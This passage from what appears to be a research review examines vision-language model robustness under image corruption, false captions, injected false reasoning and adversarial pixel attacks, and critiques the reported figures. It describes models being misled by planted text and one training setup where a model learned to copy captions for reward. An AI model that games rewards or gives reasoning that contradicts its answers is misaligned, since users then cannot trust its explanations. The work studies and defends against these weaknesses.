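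The advantage of thinking nearly disappears under the strongest upsampling. The 8B model's accuracy falls to about 26.3% when it answers directly and 26.9% in the Thinking version, a difference of about two questions. At the middle upsampling level, the 4B model does slightly worse with thinking (24.4%) than without it (26.3%). If this corruption crops away most of the picture, as the scores suggest, long reasoning apparently can't make up for the missing evidence. Thinking also seems to raise clean scores mostly by getting more out of the picture, since better guessing from the wording alone would have survived the crop. Scores for the Thinking versions without images would test this.

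Another possible cause is the 8,192-token limit on the Thinking versions' output. A reply cut off before the final answer letter would count as wrong, so if a confusing picture leads to longer reasoning, some of the lost accuracy could come from unfinished replies.

Large losses are also much more common with thinking. On MMMU-Pro, 13.2% of the settings lowered the Thinking versions' accuracy by more than 10 points, while none did so for the same two sizes answering directly. However, the 4B model could hardly have lost 10 points when answering directly, because the images add only 7.1 points to its accuracy in that mode.

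The comparison uses only 324 MMMU-Pro questions, so the difference between two models typically has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The clean gain of 14.8 points is far larger than that, but the gains of 0.6 and −1.9 points under upsampling are indistinguishable from zero. The Thinking versions also choose tokens partly at random, so a lucky clean run could account for some of the drop from 14.8 to 11.5. They were also trained differently, so their gain doesn't come only from writing more before answering. The chain-of-thought prompt better isolates the effect of writing more because it leaves the weights and decoding unchanged, and its gains are smaller or negative.

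### Larger models keep most of their lead

Model size has a weak effect on the average drop. Saxena and colleagues fitted a line relating the average drop to model size for three model families on each of the two benchmarks. In five of the six fits, the drop shrank by 0.4 to 1.7 points for a tenfold increase in parameters. Each fit uses only two or three models, so these slopes are rough.

The exception is Qwen3-VL on MMMU-Pro, where the drop under corruption grows by about 3 points for a tenfold increase in model size. The 30B model benefits much more from the images than the 4B model, so corrupting them lowers its score more. Its lead shrinks from 9.2 points on clean images to an average of 6.7 under corruption and about 4 under the strongest upsampling. The lead does not shrink for InternVL3.5, whose 14B model beats its 4B model by 4.7 points on clean MMMU-Pro and by about 5.3 on average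 under corruption.

### Cropping the picture as a step in reasoning

Some models use visual chain of thought, reasoning with images as well as words. For example, a model asked what a doctor in a picture is holding might first draw a box around her hand, crop that region, and then answer from both the crop and the full picture. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the benefits of this technique survive corruption.

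They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5 and VisCoT, with and without the cropping step. The questions came from four datasets covering birds (CUB), scanned receipts (SROIE), documents (DocVQA) and photographs containing text (TextCaps). They altered the images with eight corruptions from ImageNet-C and four attacks that search for small harmful changes, for a total of 96 comparisons.

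With cropping, the models lost an average of 26.3% of their accuracy, compared with 18.6% without it. Cropping still gave the higher accuracy in 79 of the 96 comparisons. Xu and colleagues conclude that it makes models more accurate but less robust. Their published accuracies give these surviving gains from cropping, in points, averaged over the two models:

| Dataset | Clean gain | Under eight corruptions | Under four attacks |
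|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 18.0 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| SROIE (receipts) | 24.4 | 19.5 | 7.6 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 9.5 | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| TextCaps (text in photographs) | 10.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Average | 15.7 | 9.4 | 5.1 |

Ordinary corruption removes about 40% of the average gain, but the loss varies greatly by dataset. Cropping keeps nearly all of its benefit on documents and most of it on receipts, but almost none on TextCaps. Cropping probably helps so much on receipts because it magnifies the text. These models shrink a whole receipt to a few hundred pixels, so a crop can make small print readable, and it should still do so when the image is moderately corrupted.

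Xu and colleagues attribute the fragility to the crops. They found that answer accuracy fell more when the predicted boxes matched the correct ones less closely. This makes sense, because a blurred picture can lead the model to crop the wrong region, which gives it misleading evidence alongside the full picture. But the correlation doesn't rule out that heavier damage worsens cropping and answering separately.

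Adding Grounding DINO as a remedy raised accuracy on damaged images by about 6% on average. Grounding DINO is a separate detector that finds regions matching the question and supplies them as extra crops. The gain fits the explanation, but extra crops might help on clean images too, so a useful test would be whether the detector helps more as damage increases.

Xu and colleagues report a larger relative drop with cropping in 70 of 96 comparisons, but their printed figures show it in only 64. These include 41 of the 48 comparisons on birds and TextCaps, but only 23 of the 48 on receipts and documents, or about half. The printed relative drops without cropping also average about 20%, not the reported 18.6%. For LLaVA-1.5 on receipts under zoom blur, one table lists 30% accuracy and another implies 3%. If 3% is right, the gain that remains on receipts under corruption is 17.8 points, not 19.5.

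The samples are apparently small. All the scores on birds are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests 50 questions and a standard error of about 7 points for each score. Some results without cropping also look implausible. Zoom blur raised VisCoT's accuracy on TextCaps from 56% to 65%, though blur should make text harder to read. Such increases lower the average relative drop without cropping and so exaggerate the contrast with cropping. Both models are also from an older generation and scored at most 26.5% on undamaged documents, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in current systems.

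### Misleading text after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is another common way to improve reasoning. The model writes out an attempt at each question, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, tested five models that other groups had built this way from Qwen2.5-VL-7B: SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial.

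Zhao and colleagues tested models with false claims rather than blur or typing errors. In some runs, they added a false caption before the question, such as a statement that the cat is to the left of the sofa when it is on the right. In others, they wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning and included the false claim there. This tests whether the model relies on the text or the picture, so a model that is better at reading text could be easier to mislead.

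In a control test, adding the uninformative caption "This is an image." barely changed accuracy, while a correct caption raised it and a false one lowered it. The effect of adding a caption therefore depends on its content.

Fine-tuning did not improve average accuracy on the clean benchmarks. Across the five spatial benchmarks in the main test, the original Qwen2.5-VL averaged 72.4%, and the five fine-tuned models averaged between 68.7% and 72.3%. Written reasoning did not clearly help either. When Zhao and colleagues made the fine-tuned models skip it, accuracy rose in 12 of 25 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one.

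False captions and false reasoning both lowered accuracy substantially on these benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues give exact figures for a related task, drawing a box around a described object. The false text placed the object on the wrong side of the picture. Losses are expressed as shares of the average box score, which measures overlap with the correct box.

| Model | Built on | Correct boxes, normal prompt | Loss from false caption | Loss from false reasoning |
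|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | | 86.4% | 6% | not tested |
| VLAA-Thinker | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.1% | 6% | 22% |
| SpaceR | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.6% | 39% | 80% |
| Vision-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.4% | 13% | 11% |
| Video-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.7% | 52% | 19% |
| InternVL3-8B | | 75.7% | 20% | not tested |
| SenseNova-SI | InternVL3-8B | 89.7% | 2% | not tested |

None of the four models built on Qwen2.5-VL beats it here, with or without the false caption. Fine-tuning for spatial reasoning, however, left SenseNova-SI both more accurate than InternVL3 and much harder to mislead, so further training doesn't have to make a model easier to mislead. It is unclear why SenseNova-SI differs from the others, since the models' training data and methods both vary.

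#### Right answers with the wrong reasoning

Zhao and colleagues also used a separate language model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether each final answer matched the reasoning before it. For example, a model might reason that a boat is far from some plants and then choose "next to each other". Even if that answer is correct, the reasoning would mislead anyone who read it. The models that kept the most accuracy under false reasoning also had the most mismatches, even with normal prompts. They seem to have reached the right answer without correcting the false reasoning before it.

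Human annotators checked 600 replies from SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial, two-thirds of which began with false reasoning, and found that the final answer matched the reasoning in 70.8%. The automatic judge put this figure at 65.3%, so it somewhat overstates how often answers and reasoning disagree, but its verdicts matched the annotators' on 91.8% of replies.

The models still make these errors when they aren't forced to choose an answer. When Zhao and colleagues added an "I'm not sure" option, the five models chose it on average for 0.3% to 9.9% of the questions with false captions, and about as often with normal prompts. Accuracy under false captions fell by a further 0.4 to 3.6 points.

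A model's confidence on the normal prompt may help filter out answers that misleading text would change. When one of SpaceR's answers survived false reasoning and another didn't, the survivor had the higher original probability for the correct option about 94% of the time. But a user doesn't know which option is correct. For a measure that needs no answer key, based on how evenly the model spreads its probability, the figure was 78% for SpaceR and 66% for Vision-R1.

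#### Closed models and altered training examples

Four closed models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) lost less accuracy than the open ones, and their answers matched their reasoning more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. The comparison isn't quite equal. Outsiders can't write the beginning of a closed model's reasoning, so Zhao and colleagues put the false reasoning in the prompt and insisted that the model continue from it. They also left out replies that contained no answer.

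The correct response to a false caption isn't always obvious. One caption said that a picture of four bananas contained none. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four, then answered zero because it treated the caption as a premise of the question. That answer is wrong for the benchmark and probably for most users, but the model didn't misread the image.

To study training directly, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 47,000 spatial and counting questions, with and without 2,100 geometry problems. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. In a third version, each spatial or counting question had a 40% chance of including an added caption or first line of reasoning, which was equally likely to be true or false. Including true captions mattered because a model that saw only false ones could learn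 to reject every caption.

As training went on, accuracy rose on normal prompts and under false captions and false reasoning, so at least part of the gain survived in this controlled comparison. With altered examples, accuracy under false captions came close to the normal level, but false reasoning still lowered accuracy more. Answers also still tended to become less consistent with the reasoning.

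Rewarding correct answers only when they matched the model's reasoning kept the answers and reasoning consistent. Combining that reward with altered examples backfired, because the model learned to copy the caption, which earns full reward whenever the caption is true. Results also varied between random seeds, sometimes more than between training sets, so comparing a single pair of fine-tuned models gives only weak evidence of how a training method affects robustness.

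### Comparing training methods as damage grows

Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, compared several ways of doing reinforcement learning. GRPO gives every token in a correct answer the same credit, including tokens that have nothing to do with the picture. RECAP gives more credit to the steps leading up to moments when the model looks back at the image. It finds these moments from $a_t$, the share of attention that token $t$ gives to the image, and $\bar a_t$, the average of that share over the previous 16 tokens:

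$$z_t = \frac{\max(a_t - \bar a_t,\, 0)}{\bar a_t}.$$

A high $z_t$ marks a sudden return of attention to the image after a stretch of purely verbal reasoning. These returns seem to matter, since blocking attention to the image at the peaks lowered accuracy by an average of 4.8 points across three models, compared with 1.2 points when it was blocked at random other positions.

Kang and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on HallusionBench, a set of mostly yes-or-no questions designed to expose unsupported assumptions about pictures. VPPO, an earlier training method, gives extra weight to tokens that depend on the image. The image rows show results at the strongest setting of each kind of damage, and the last row averages results over five rewordings of each question.

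| Input | GRPO | VPPO | RECAP | RECAP's lead over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.8% | 64.2% | 66.6% | 3.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 53.4% | 54.0% | 58.5% | 5.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 10 | 53.9% | 54.6% | 57.0% | 3.1 |
| 30% of patches turned grey | 52.1% | 53.2% | 59.0% | 6.9 |
| Unrelated icon in a corner | 58.9% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 4.3 |
| Reworded questions | 62.2% | 63.4% | 66.0% | 3.8 |

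RECAP keeps its lead over GRPO under every kind of damage, and the lead grows under three of the four image changes. This is the opposite of the pattern for thinking and cropping, and it suggests that a higher clean score needn't come with a larger drop. VPPO's smaller lead over GRPO shrinks from 1.4 points to between 0.6 and 1.1 on damaged images. Kang and colleagues write that RECAP's lead narrows slightly when patches are missing, but their figures show it widening from 3.8 to 6.9 points, so either the statement or the figures must be wrong. GRPO's 52.1% with missing patches is close to chance on yes-or-no questions, which leaves it little room to fall further.

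Rewording the questions lowered average accuracy by less than a point for every method on all three models tested, but scores varied more between wordings with GRPO than with RECAP. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the standard deviation across wordings was 2.8 points for GRPO and 0.8 for RECAP. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and Kang and colleagues checked a fifth of them by hand and rejected about 8%. Some of the unchecked rewordings probably changed the meaning too, though every method was tested on the same questions.

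RECAP's advantage is mostly limited to long answers. When about 30 tokens are enough to reach the correct answer, it does no better than GRPO, presumably because the model has no time to drift away from the image. RECAP keeps its lead over GRPO on damaged images, but those results leave out the model before reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether GRPO still beats that starting model. GRPO leads it by only 2.7 points on clean images, so a slightly larger drop for GRPO than for the starting model would erase the lead.

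## Do the results carry over to documents and real photographs?

The results carry over only in part. Glass blur and warping do a lot of harm on documents and charts, as they do on scenes. But simulated damage has lowered current models' scores on documents much less than printing and photographing the pages has, so a model whose score barely drops under simulated damage may still do badly on photographed pages.

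### When one digit is the answer

A hospital corridor is still recognisable in a blurred photograph, but the total on a receipt may appear only once, and a missing digit may be impossible to recover from the rest of the page. If a question depends on 20 digits in a table, and a model reads each digit correctly 99% of the time with independent errors, it gets all 20 right 82% of the time. At 97% per digit, that falls to 54%. A slight loss of legibility can therefore greatly reduce accuracy even when the layout stays clear.

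The resulting errors are easy to miss. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tests how well models transcribe whole pages. In one example, GLM-OCR, a specialised document model, changed a total of USD 426,370.00 to 420,370.00 but copied the amount in words correctly. That page was undamaged, so such errors can occur without corruption. In another example, Gemini 3.1 Pro transcribed revenue growth of +11% correctly from the clean page but as 112% from a version with simulated uneven lighting.

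### Charts have a worse worst case

Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, built OCR-Robust, a set of 812 questions that require a model to read text in a picture (optical character recognition, or OCR) and reason about it. Of these, 482 are about documents, receipts, handwriting and similar material, and 330 are about charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

They first tried 18 corruptions on six models with 100 questions. To put the corruptions on a common scale, they set the strengths by LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to measure how different two pictures look. At the same four LPIPS distances, glass blur removed an average of 44.5% of the models' accuracy and fog only 4.0%. The harm varied even when the measured visual change was the same, perhaps because the thin strokes of letters take up so little of a page.

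Cheng and colleagues excluded pixelation, which did the most harm, because it made characters unrecognisable. They chose glass blur, motion blur, elastic warping, colour shift and snow, partly because these distinguished well between models, and applied each at three levels. The scores therefore reflect selected hard cases rather than an ordinary mix of damage. The 18 types of corruption they considered did not include JPEG compression, which affects most phone pictures.

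Let $A$ be a model's clean accuracy as a fraction and $A_{c,s}$ its accuracy under corruption $c$ at level $s$. Average retention, worst-case retention and the combined index are

$$\text{RCR} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c,s}\min\Big(\frac{A_{c,s}}{A},\,1\Big), \qquad \text{WCR} = \frac{\min_{c,s} A_{c,s}}{A}, \qquad \text{CRI} = \sqrt[3]{A \cdot \text{RCR} \cdot \text{WCR}}.$$

On charts, Gemini 3 Flash has $A = 0.715$, an average retention of 0.980 and a worst-case retention of 0.860. The product is 0.603, and its cube root gives an index of 0.845, the highest of the 18 systems. These are the results for seven of them:

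| System | Documents: clean (%) | Average retention | Worst case | Charts: clean (%) | Average retention | Worst case | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7 | 0.986 | 0.920 | 71.5 | 0.980 | 0.860 | 0.845 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7 | 0.911 | 0.799 | 71.8 | 0.876 | 0.717 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7 | 0.961 | 0.875 | 78.2 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 0.758 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 62.9 | 0.933 | 0.794 | 61.5 | 0.941 | 0.650 | 0.722 |
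| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.8 | 0.939 | 0.838 | 55.5 | 0.912 | 0.738 | 0.720 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 | 0.903 | 0.770 | 49.4 | 0.921 | 0.632 | 0.660 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 + GPT-5.1 | 52.9 | 0.902 | 0.753 | 26.4 | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.593 |

Across all 18 systems, average retention is similar on the two halves of the benchmark, at 0.94 on documents and 0.91 on charts. Worst-case retention differs much more, at 0.826 on documents and 0.676 on charts, so the systems mostly fail on charts under particular corruptions.

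Colour shift is one of the main causes, and at its highest level it removed more than 40% of some models' accuracy on charts. The software moves the red, green and blue layers of the picture 3 to 5 pixels apart, which leaves a coloured ghost beside every thin line. This makes the effect closer to a spatial corruption than to the colour changes in MLLM-IC, which were among that benchmark's mildest corruptions.

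In the last row of the table, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 transcribes the picture and GPT-5.1 answers from the text alone. This pipeline keeps the largest share of its accuracy on charts, but its accuracy is low even on clean charts. When given the picture, GPT-5.1 answers 49.7% of the clean chart questions correctly, nearly twice as many as the pipeline. A transcription probably leaves out details such as the height of a bar.

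When each model faces its own worst condition, the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B retains about the same share of its clean accuracy as the ordinary version. Cheng and colleagues conclude that thinking improves clean accuracy but not robustness. Yet the Thinking version keeps much of its lead in points, which falls from 28.8 on clean charts to about 17.6 in the worst case. Gemini 3 Flash shows the difference between clean accuracy and robustness more clearly. It trails the Thinking version by 6.7 points on clean charts but leads it by about 12.7 in the worst case.

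InternVL3.5-14B also retains more than the 38B version. This is only weak evidence against larger models being more robust, because the 95% interval for the 38B model's worst case on charts runs from 0.560 to 0.733, almost reaching the 14B model's 0.738.

### An older comparison of reading and scenes

Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*, applied the same 19 corruptions at five levels to two existing benchmarks. TextVQA-C asks about text in photographs and GQA-C about objects and their positions. They tested only LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. On uncorrupted images, it answered 57.5% of the text questions and 62.5% of the scene questions correctly. The table gives the approximate drops in accuracy at the strongest corruption level, in percentage points.

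| Corruption | Text questions | Scene questions |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 2 | 13 |
| Impulse noise | 5 | 13 |
| Elastic warping | 6 | 13 |
| Contrast | 6 | 10 |
| Zoom blur | 13 | 11 |
| Pixelation | 13 | 18 |

Usama and colleagues conclude that blur and snow do the most harm to reading, and frost, impulse noise and glass blur to answering scene questions. They contradict themselves on glass blur, calling it the mildest blur for text in one place and one of the worst in another.

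More surprisingly, scores fell more on scene questions than on text questions under five of these six corruptions. In Res-Bench, shrinking pictures harmed text reading far more than coarse perception, and glass blur was very harmful in OCR-Robust. A likely explanation is that the usual TextVQA prompt for LLaVA-1.5 lists words that separate software has already read from the picture. Usama and colleagues don't mention such a list, but if they used one made from the clean pictures, the model could still find many answers in it when the image was illegible.

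### Does synthetic damage predict real damage?

One approach is to compare the pictures themselves. The appendix to *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, the paper behind MLLM-IC, does this for motion blur, using 4,913 sharp photographs and their counterparts with real blur. It uses the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two collections of pictures by the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from them. The distance was 15.9 between the real and synthetic blur, 22.9 between the sharp pictures and the real blur, and 26.8 between the sharp pictures and the synthetic blur.

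Qiu, Kan and colleagues take this as a sign that synthetic blur is a faithful approximation, although they also call the gap between synthetic and real corruption uncertain. Synthetic blur moves the pictures in roughly the right direction, but leaves them more than two-thirds as far from real blur as the sharp pictures are. The comparison covers a single corruption at one severity, and it involves no questions or answers. Two blurs with similar statistics could still differ in whether they leave a price tag readable.

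A more direct test is whether models that do well on synthetic damage also do well on real damage. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this with models that label every pixel of a street scene, not with language models. Scores averaged over 15 synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with scores on real bad-weather and night photographs. For single conditions, the correlation was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between synthetic brightness and real night. The low figure for night is unsurprising because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. Some of the overall correlation must also arise because some models are better at the task in any weather.

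Real darkness may also affect language models differently from simulated darkness. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) estimates the layer by which a model has extracted the information it uses from the image tokens. In five models, this point came 2.25 to 2.57 layers earlier for 543 real low-light photographs than predicted from the synthetic tests. The photographs have no well-lit copies for comparison, so the darkness may not be the cause.

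#### From the camera to the model

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *R-Bench*, divided a picture's journey to a model into seven steps and assigned 33 corruptions to them:

| Step | Examples | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Moving subject, glaring or poor light, obstacle | 0.578 |
| Camera | Fogged, shaking or partly covered lens | 0.572 |
| Conversion to digital | Sensor noise | 0.614 |
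| Compression | JPEG, reduced colours | 0.656 |
| Transmission | Lost or repeated blocks | 0.657 |
| Decoding | Wrong brightness or saturation | 0.620 |
| Enhancement | Oversharpening, denoising artefacts | 0.634 |

The researchers collected real damage for the first two steps. A robot photographed a scene, the team changed the light or disturbed the camera, and the robot immediately photographed the scene again. Software produced the damage for the other five steps. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, short answers and captions, which the researchers scored from 0 to 1.

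They tested 20 models from 2024 and earlier, and most scored lowest on the two steps with real damage. The researchers conclude that real damage has a far larger effect than simulated damage. But the five people they tested also scored lowest on those two steps, so the pictures or questions may have been harder. The published multiple-choice scores are consistent with 170, 161 and 164 questions at the low, medium and high strengths, which add up to the full 495. Each question therefore seems to appear with only one kind and strength of damage, so comparing steps also means comparing different questions.

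The strength levels may be in the wrong order. For six of the 20 models, including GPT-4o, the published accuracies fit the same counts only if two neighbouring levels are swapped. After the swap, accuracy no longer falls steadily for any of the six.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also report relative robustness, which multiplies a model's score on the clean picture by the agreement between its clean and damaged answers. For multiple-choice questions, this is the share that the model answers correctly both times, so models with high clean accuracy still have an advantage. GPT-4o scored highest overall on both damaged pictures (0.635) and relative robustness (0.491). Real damage may have been particularly hard for it, because it fell furthest behind people on pictures with obstacles, camera shake or extreme light.

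#### The same page, simulated and photographed

PureDocBench, the benchmark in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, avoids the problem of different questions by using the same 1,475 generated pages in three versions, one clean, one with simulated damage and one recaptured. For the recaptured version, people photographed prints, photocopies and screens with a phone, or took screenshots that then went through social-media compression. The score, out of 100, averages the accuracy of text, formulas and tables. The 58 models include releases up to September 2026.

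| Model | Clean score | Drop, simulated damage | Drop, real damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 87.2 | 7.8 | 18.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.0 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0 | 0.8 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.1 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.4 | 0.6 | 12.3 |
| Average of 58 models | 68.8 | 3.3 | 11.6 |

Simulated damage lowered the scores of the last four models in the table by 0.6 to 0.9 points. On the recaptured pages, results for the same four ranged from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 12.3, so the simulation would not have helped anyone choose between them. TeleOCR, a specialised document model, had the best clean score but scored well below several general-purpose models on the recaptured pages.

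The simulation may have been too mild, and stronger settings might have separated the models better. Reviewers also judged 83 of the recaptured pages very difficult to read. Even if every model had scored zero on those pages, they would account for only about 4 of the 11.6 points. Leaving them out hardly changed the rankings.

*When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) includes an easy way to check the strength of a simulation, which is to measure the share of common words, such as "the", among those that a text-recognition program extracts. The share was 34.9% for the digital originals, 23.7% for simulated scans and 15.3% for real ones, so the simulation was too weak. Even so, it lowered the score of answers based on Tesseract, an older recognition program, from 0.825 to 0.244. When a vision-language model read the same simulated scans, the score was 0.756.

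*Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) physically recaptured an existing document benchmark and found that specialised models read flat, evenly lit scans almost as accurately as the digital originals.

### Damage arrives in combination

On a phone, the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise. The phone then smooths, sharpens and compresses the picture, and a messaging app may shrink and compress it again. The order matters. If software adds noise and then applies a Gaussian blur with a radius of 1 pixel, only about 28% of the noise remains. In a camera, the noise comes after the lens blur, so the lens blur doesn't reduce it.

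Tests that apply one corruption at a time leave all of this out, partly because there are so many combinations. VLM-RobustBench's 42 graded corruptions at three levels would make 7,749 pairs, even ignoring order. R-Bench covers the steps of the chain but corrupts each image at only one step.

Cheng and colleagues tested ten pairs of corruptions on GPT-5.1, using the document questions. Pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (6.6 points). For most other pairs, the joint drop was closer to the sum. The pixelation result is probably somewhat inflated because it is the most extreme of ten, but a gap of 6 points on 482 questions is unlikely to be pure chance. Adding glass blur to colour shift and snow made the drop slightly smaller, from 9.2 points to 7.9, a difference of about six questions.

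Real photographs combine far more than two problems. For *MDPBench* (2026), people bent or crumpled printed pages and photographed them from odd angles, with shadows, glare and cluttered backgrounds. Researchers can estimate how much one problem contributes by correcting it alone. In *DocPTBench* (2025), the error score of Dolphin, a document-reading model, rose from 20.5 on original English pages to 57.5 on photographs, then fell to 27.3 after software flattened the photographed pages. Most of this model's added error therefore came from the shape of the page rather than from the lighting or noise.

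### Photographs by blind people

The best evidence on everyday photographs comes from people who rely on these models to see. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, collected 1,859 photographs of packaged products that blind people had taken, and asked four models what each one showed. These are the shares of correct descriptions, in percent:

| Problem | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
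|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Blur | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Product partly out of frame | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Rotation | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1 | 67.8 | 36.4 | 35.5 |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 | 18.7 |
| All three | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |

A description counted as correct only if it had the product, brand and variety right, so missing one word could make it wrong. Llama, for instance, described a blurred box of "Chewy Lemonhead & Friends" only as "Lemon Head" candy. Such details matter to blind and low-vision users. One of the 86 in an accompanying survey reported that an app had identified canned pears as peaches, which the person's husband was very allergic to.

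Missing information is less likely to explain the models' errors here than in most sweeps. Garg and colleagues kept a photograph only if most of the crowdworkers who saw it could describe it and the researchers could identify the product, although they sometimes searched the web to do so.

Of the 1,130 low-quality photographs, 59% had more than one problem, which single-corruption sweeps do not test. Additional problems usually did less harm than the first. GPT-4.1 lost 20.2 points from blur alone, 14.9 from framing alone and 9.4 from rotation alone. These losses add up to 44.5 points, but it lost only 34.9 on photographs with all three problems. Blur with rotation was an exception, with a loss of 41.2 points compared with 29.6 for the sum of the two separate losses. That gap has a standard error of about 8 points, so it may be due to chance. The groups also consist of different photographs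 of different products, with no clean copies, and some may contain harder products.

Tests limited to smaller rotations can miss the damage that larger ones cause. VLM-RobustBench rotates pictures by at most 30 degrees, apart from complete flips, and the models it tested performed fairly well on the rotated pictures. Garg and colleagues counted a photograph as rotated only if it was turned more than 45 degrees. Molmo 72B, an older relative of the Molmo2 models tested in VLM-RobustBench, identified 34.5% of the products in those photographs, compared with 86.8% in the good ones.

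## What makes a model hold up better?

The strongest current evidence is for training a model to reconstruct damaged visual tokens. This raised accuracy on three models under every group of image corruptions tested. The gain averaged 2 to 3 points at the strongest corruption level, and the models still lost most of the accuracy they had lost without this training. Vision encoders trained on attacks lower accuracy somewhat on clean inputs. Restoring image features and adding captions to the training data have brought small or inconsistent gains.

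Developers have also tried repairing the input first, adding an object detector, rewarding models for returning their attention to the image, and training on misleading captions or damaged text. STRONG-VLA, from April 2026, changes the order of training by exposing robot-control models to graded image and text damage. Its results are robot success rates, which aren't comparable with accuracy on questions.

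### When is an improvement real?

A claimed improvement in robustness should pass four tests:

1. The corruptions are new to the model, as Hendrycks and Dietterich asked for ImageNet-C. Holding back only the strongest level of a familiar corruption is a weaker test than holding back the whole type.
2. Clean accuracy doesn't fall. Otherwise a smaller relative drop may bring users no benefit.
3. Accuracy rises at the severity levels where models fail. A gain under mild JPEG compression is worth little, because current models lose almost nothing there.
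4. The gain is larger than sampling error. If two versions of a model differ in whether they are right on 10% of the questions, a 1-point gain is twice its standard error only with about 4,000 questions.

Even 4,000 questions don't cover the variation between training runs, so the comparison needs several runs of each version.

### Training the encoder on attacks

Attacks on the picture do most of their harm through the vision encoder. Adversarial training exposes the encoder to them in advance:

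1. For each training picture, software searches for small pixel changes that make the encoder match the picture with the wrong text.
2. Training adjusts the encoder until it matches the altered picture with the right text.
3. Developers connect the finished encoder to a language model and train the combination as usual.
4. They can then attack the whole model during instruction tuning, while keeping the encoder fixed.

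*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* compares several image encoders in LLaVA-1.5-7B. FARE is an ordinary CLIP encoder trained further on attacked images in a way that keeps its vectors close to their original values. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on attacked images from the start, during pretraining on web-scale pictures and captions. The table averages scores across two captioning datasets, scored by CIDEr (a measure of overlap with human captions), and four question-answering datasets. The attack can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

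| Encoder | Clean captions | Clean questions (%) | Captions under attack | Questions under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 54.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 48.5 | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 51.9 | 41.6 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, attacks in instruction tuning too | 92.1 | 49.4 | 43.5 | 30.2 |

AdvXLCLIP-L protects much better than FARE and loses less clean accuracy. It still loses nearly 3 points on clean questions, and 5 points when instruction tuning also includes attacks. The researchers used 500 pictures from each dataset, so the smaller loss is only moderately certain.

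Starting from a robust encoder appears essential. When a LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder was attacked during instruction tuning, its clean accuracy on questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and its accuracy under the strongest attack stayed at zero.

These gains don't show that a model will also do better under ordinary corruption, because a model that is very fragile under attack can already be quite tolerant of random changes. The LLaVA with ordinary CLIP failed completely under attack, yet adding random noise to its clean pictures barely lowered its scores. Random noise even worked as a defence, disrupting the attack and moving the encoder's output back towards that of the clean picture. The average similarity between the two outputs rose from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 is identical. Some transfer from attacks to ordinary corruption is plausible, as with the attack-trained classifier that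 Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, but classifiers are a different kind of system.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Its three-step search for attacks roughly quadruples the compute needed for each training step, and pretraining the encoder adds more. Developers can skip the pretraining by downloading one of the robust encoders in this comparison, which are public.

### Restoring the encoder's output

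A cheaper approach leaves the encoder alone and corrects its output. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, built systems in which they could change the correction and the connection to the language model separately:

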